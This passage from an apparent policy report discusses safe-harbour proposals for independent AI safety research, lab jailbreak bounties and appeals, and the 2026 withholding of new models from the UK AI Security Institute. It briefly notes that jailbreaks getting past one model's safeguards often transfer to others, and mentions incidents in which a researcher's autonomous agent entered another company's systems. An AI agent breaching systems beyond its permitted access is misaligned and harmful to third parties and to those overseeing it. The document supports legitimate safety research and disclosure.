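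A year later, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) extended it by proposing a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programs that cover more than conventional security bugs, and a shared system for passing reports to every affected company. The shared system matters because a trick that gets past one model's safeguards often works on others, so a researcher who tells only one lab leaves the rest exposed.

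Labs have adopted the legal part of the 2024 proposal more readily than the technical part. After seeing an early draft, OpenAI extended its existing legal protection for security researchers to academic safety research and work on model vulnerabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI have also paid outsiders to find jailbreaks, but Anthropic launched its 2024 program by invitation only, and OpenAI's 2025 biology bounty required a non-disclosure agreement, so neither gave researchers the independence that Longpre and colleagues wanted.

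A researcher whom OpenAI suspends by mistake can appeal through its help centre, according to the Researcher Access Program's rules. This is better than what rejected Daybreak applicants get, since they cannot appeal, but OpenAI still reviews its own decision. No major lab appears to let an independent body approve researchers or overturn a suspension.

Labs have some reason to hesitate, since anyone they catch misusing a model can claim to be doing research. A safe harbour that delayed bans would give that person more time to misuse the model. The proposal limits this risk by protecting only people who follow disclosure rules, but a lab may not know whether someone will report a flaw until well after they have found it. The lab could reduce the danger by restricting a suspicious account to safer models during an appeal, which would let most honest projects continue.

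The July incidents point to another limit of safe harbours. A lab can promise not to sue a researcher, but it can't make that promise for a company whose systems the researcher's agent has entered. Safe harbours written for people who type prompts into a chatbot will need containment rules if they are to cover research with autonomous agents.

### Models withheld from the UK institute

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved American organisations without first giving the UK's AISI access. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. Anthropic said only that it was working with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad.

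*Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that AISI did test OpenAI's Astra model around its release. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) describes British fears that the US government would become the only one reviewing frontier models.

Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Both companies declined to comment (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

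The official's account could fit AISI's test of Astra if US officials had already finished with that model. The security argument is weaker for Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, listed these as the models affected. Keeping them from a friendly government's testers before launch did little to protect American systems, because customers could use them from launch day. The argument is stronger for a restricted model such as Mythos 5.1.

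The White House's request is enough to explain Anthropic's decision. There is no public evidence that the decision was punishment, though it might look that way because AISI had published its account of Mythos 5's behaviour only four weeks before Mythos 5.1 launched. Whatever the motive, AISI had no way to insist on access.

The Trump administration reversed its position by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI would keep testing the most powerful models before release. The Telegraph reported that he had lobbied for the change. It is unclear whether AISI then received Mythos 5.1.

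Narayan was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models, but didn't promise that the arrangement would last. He told Bloomberg that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).
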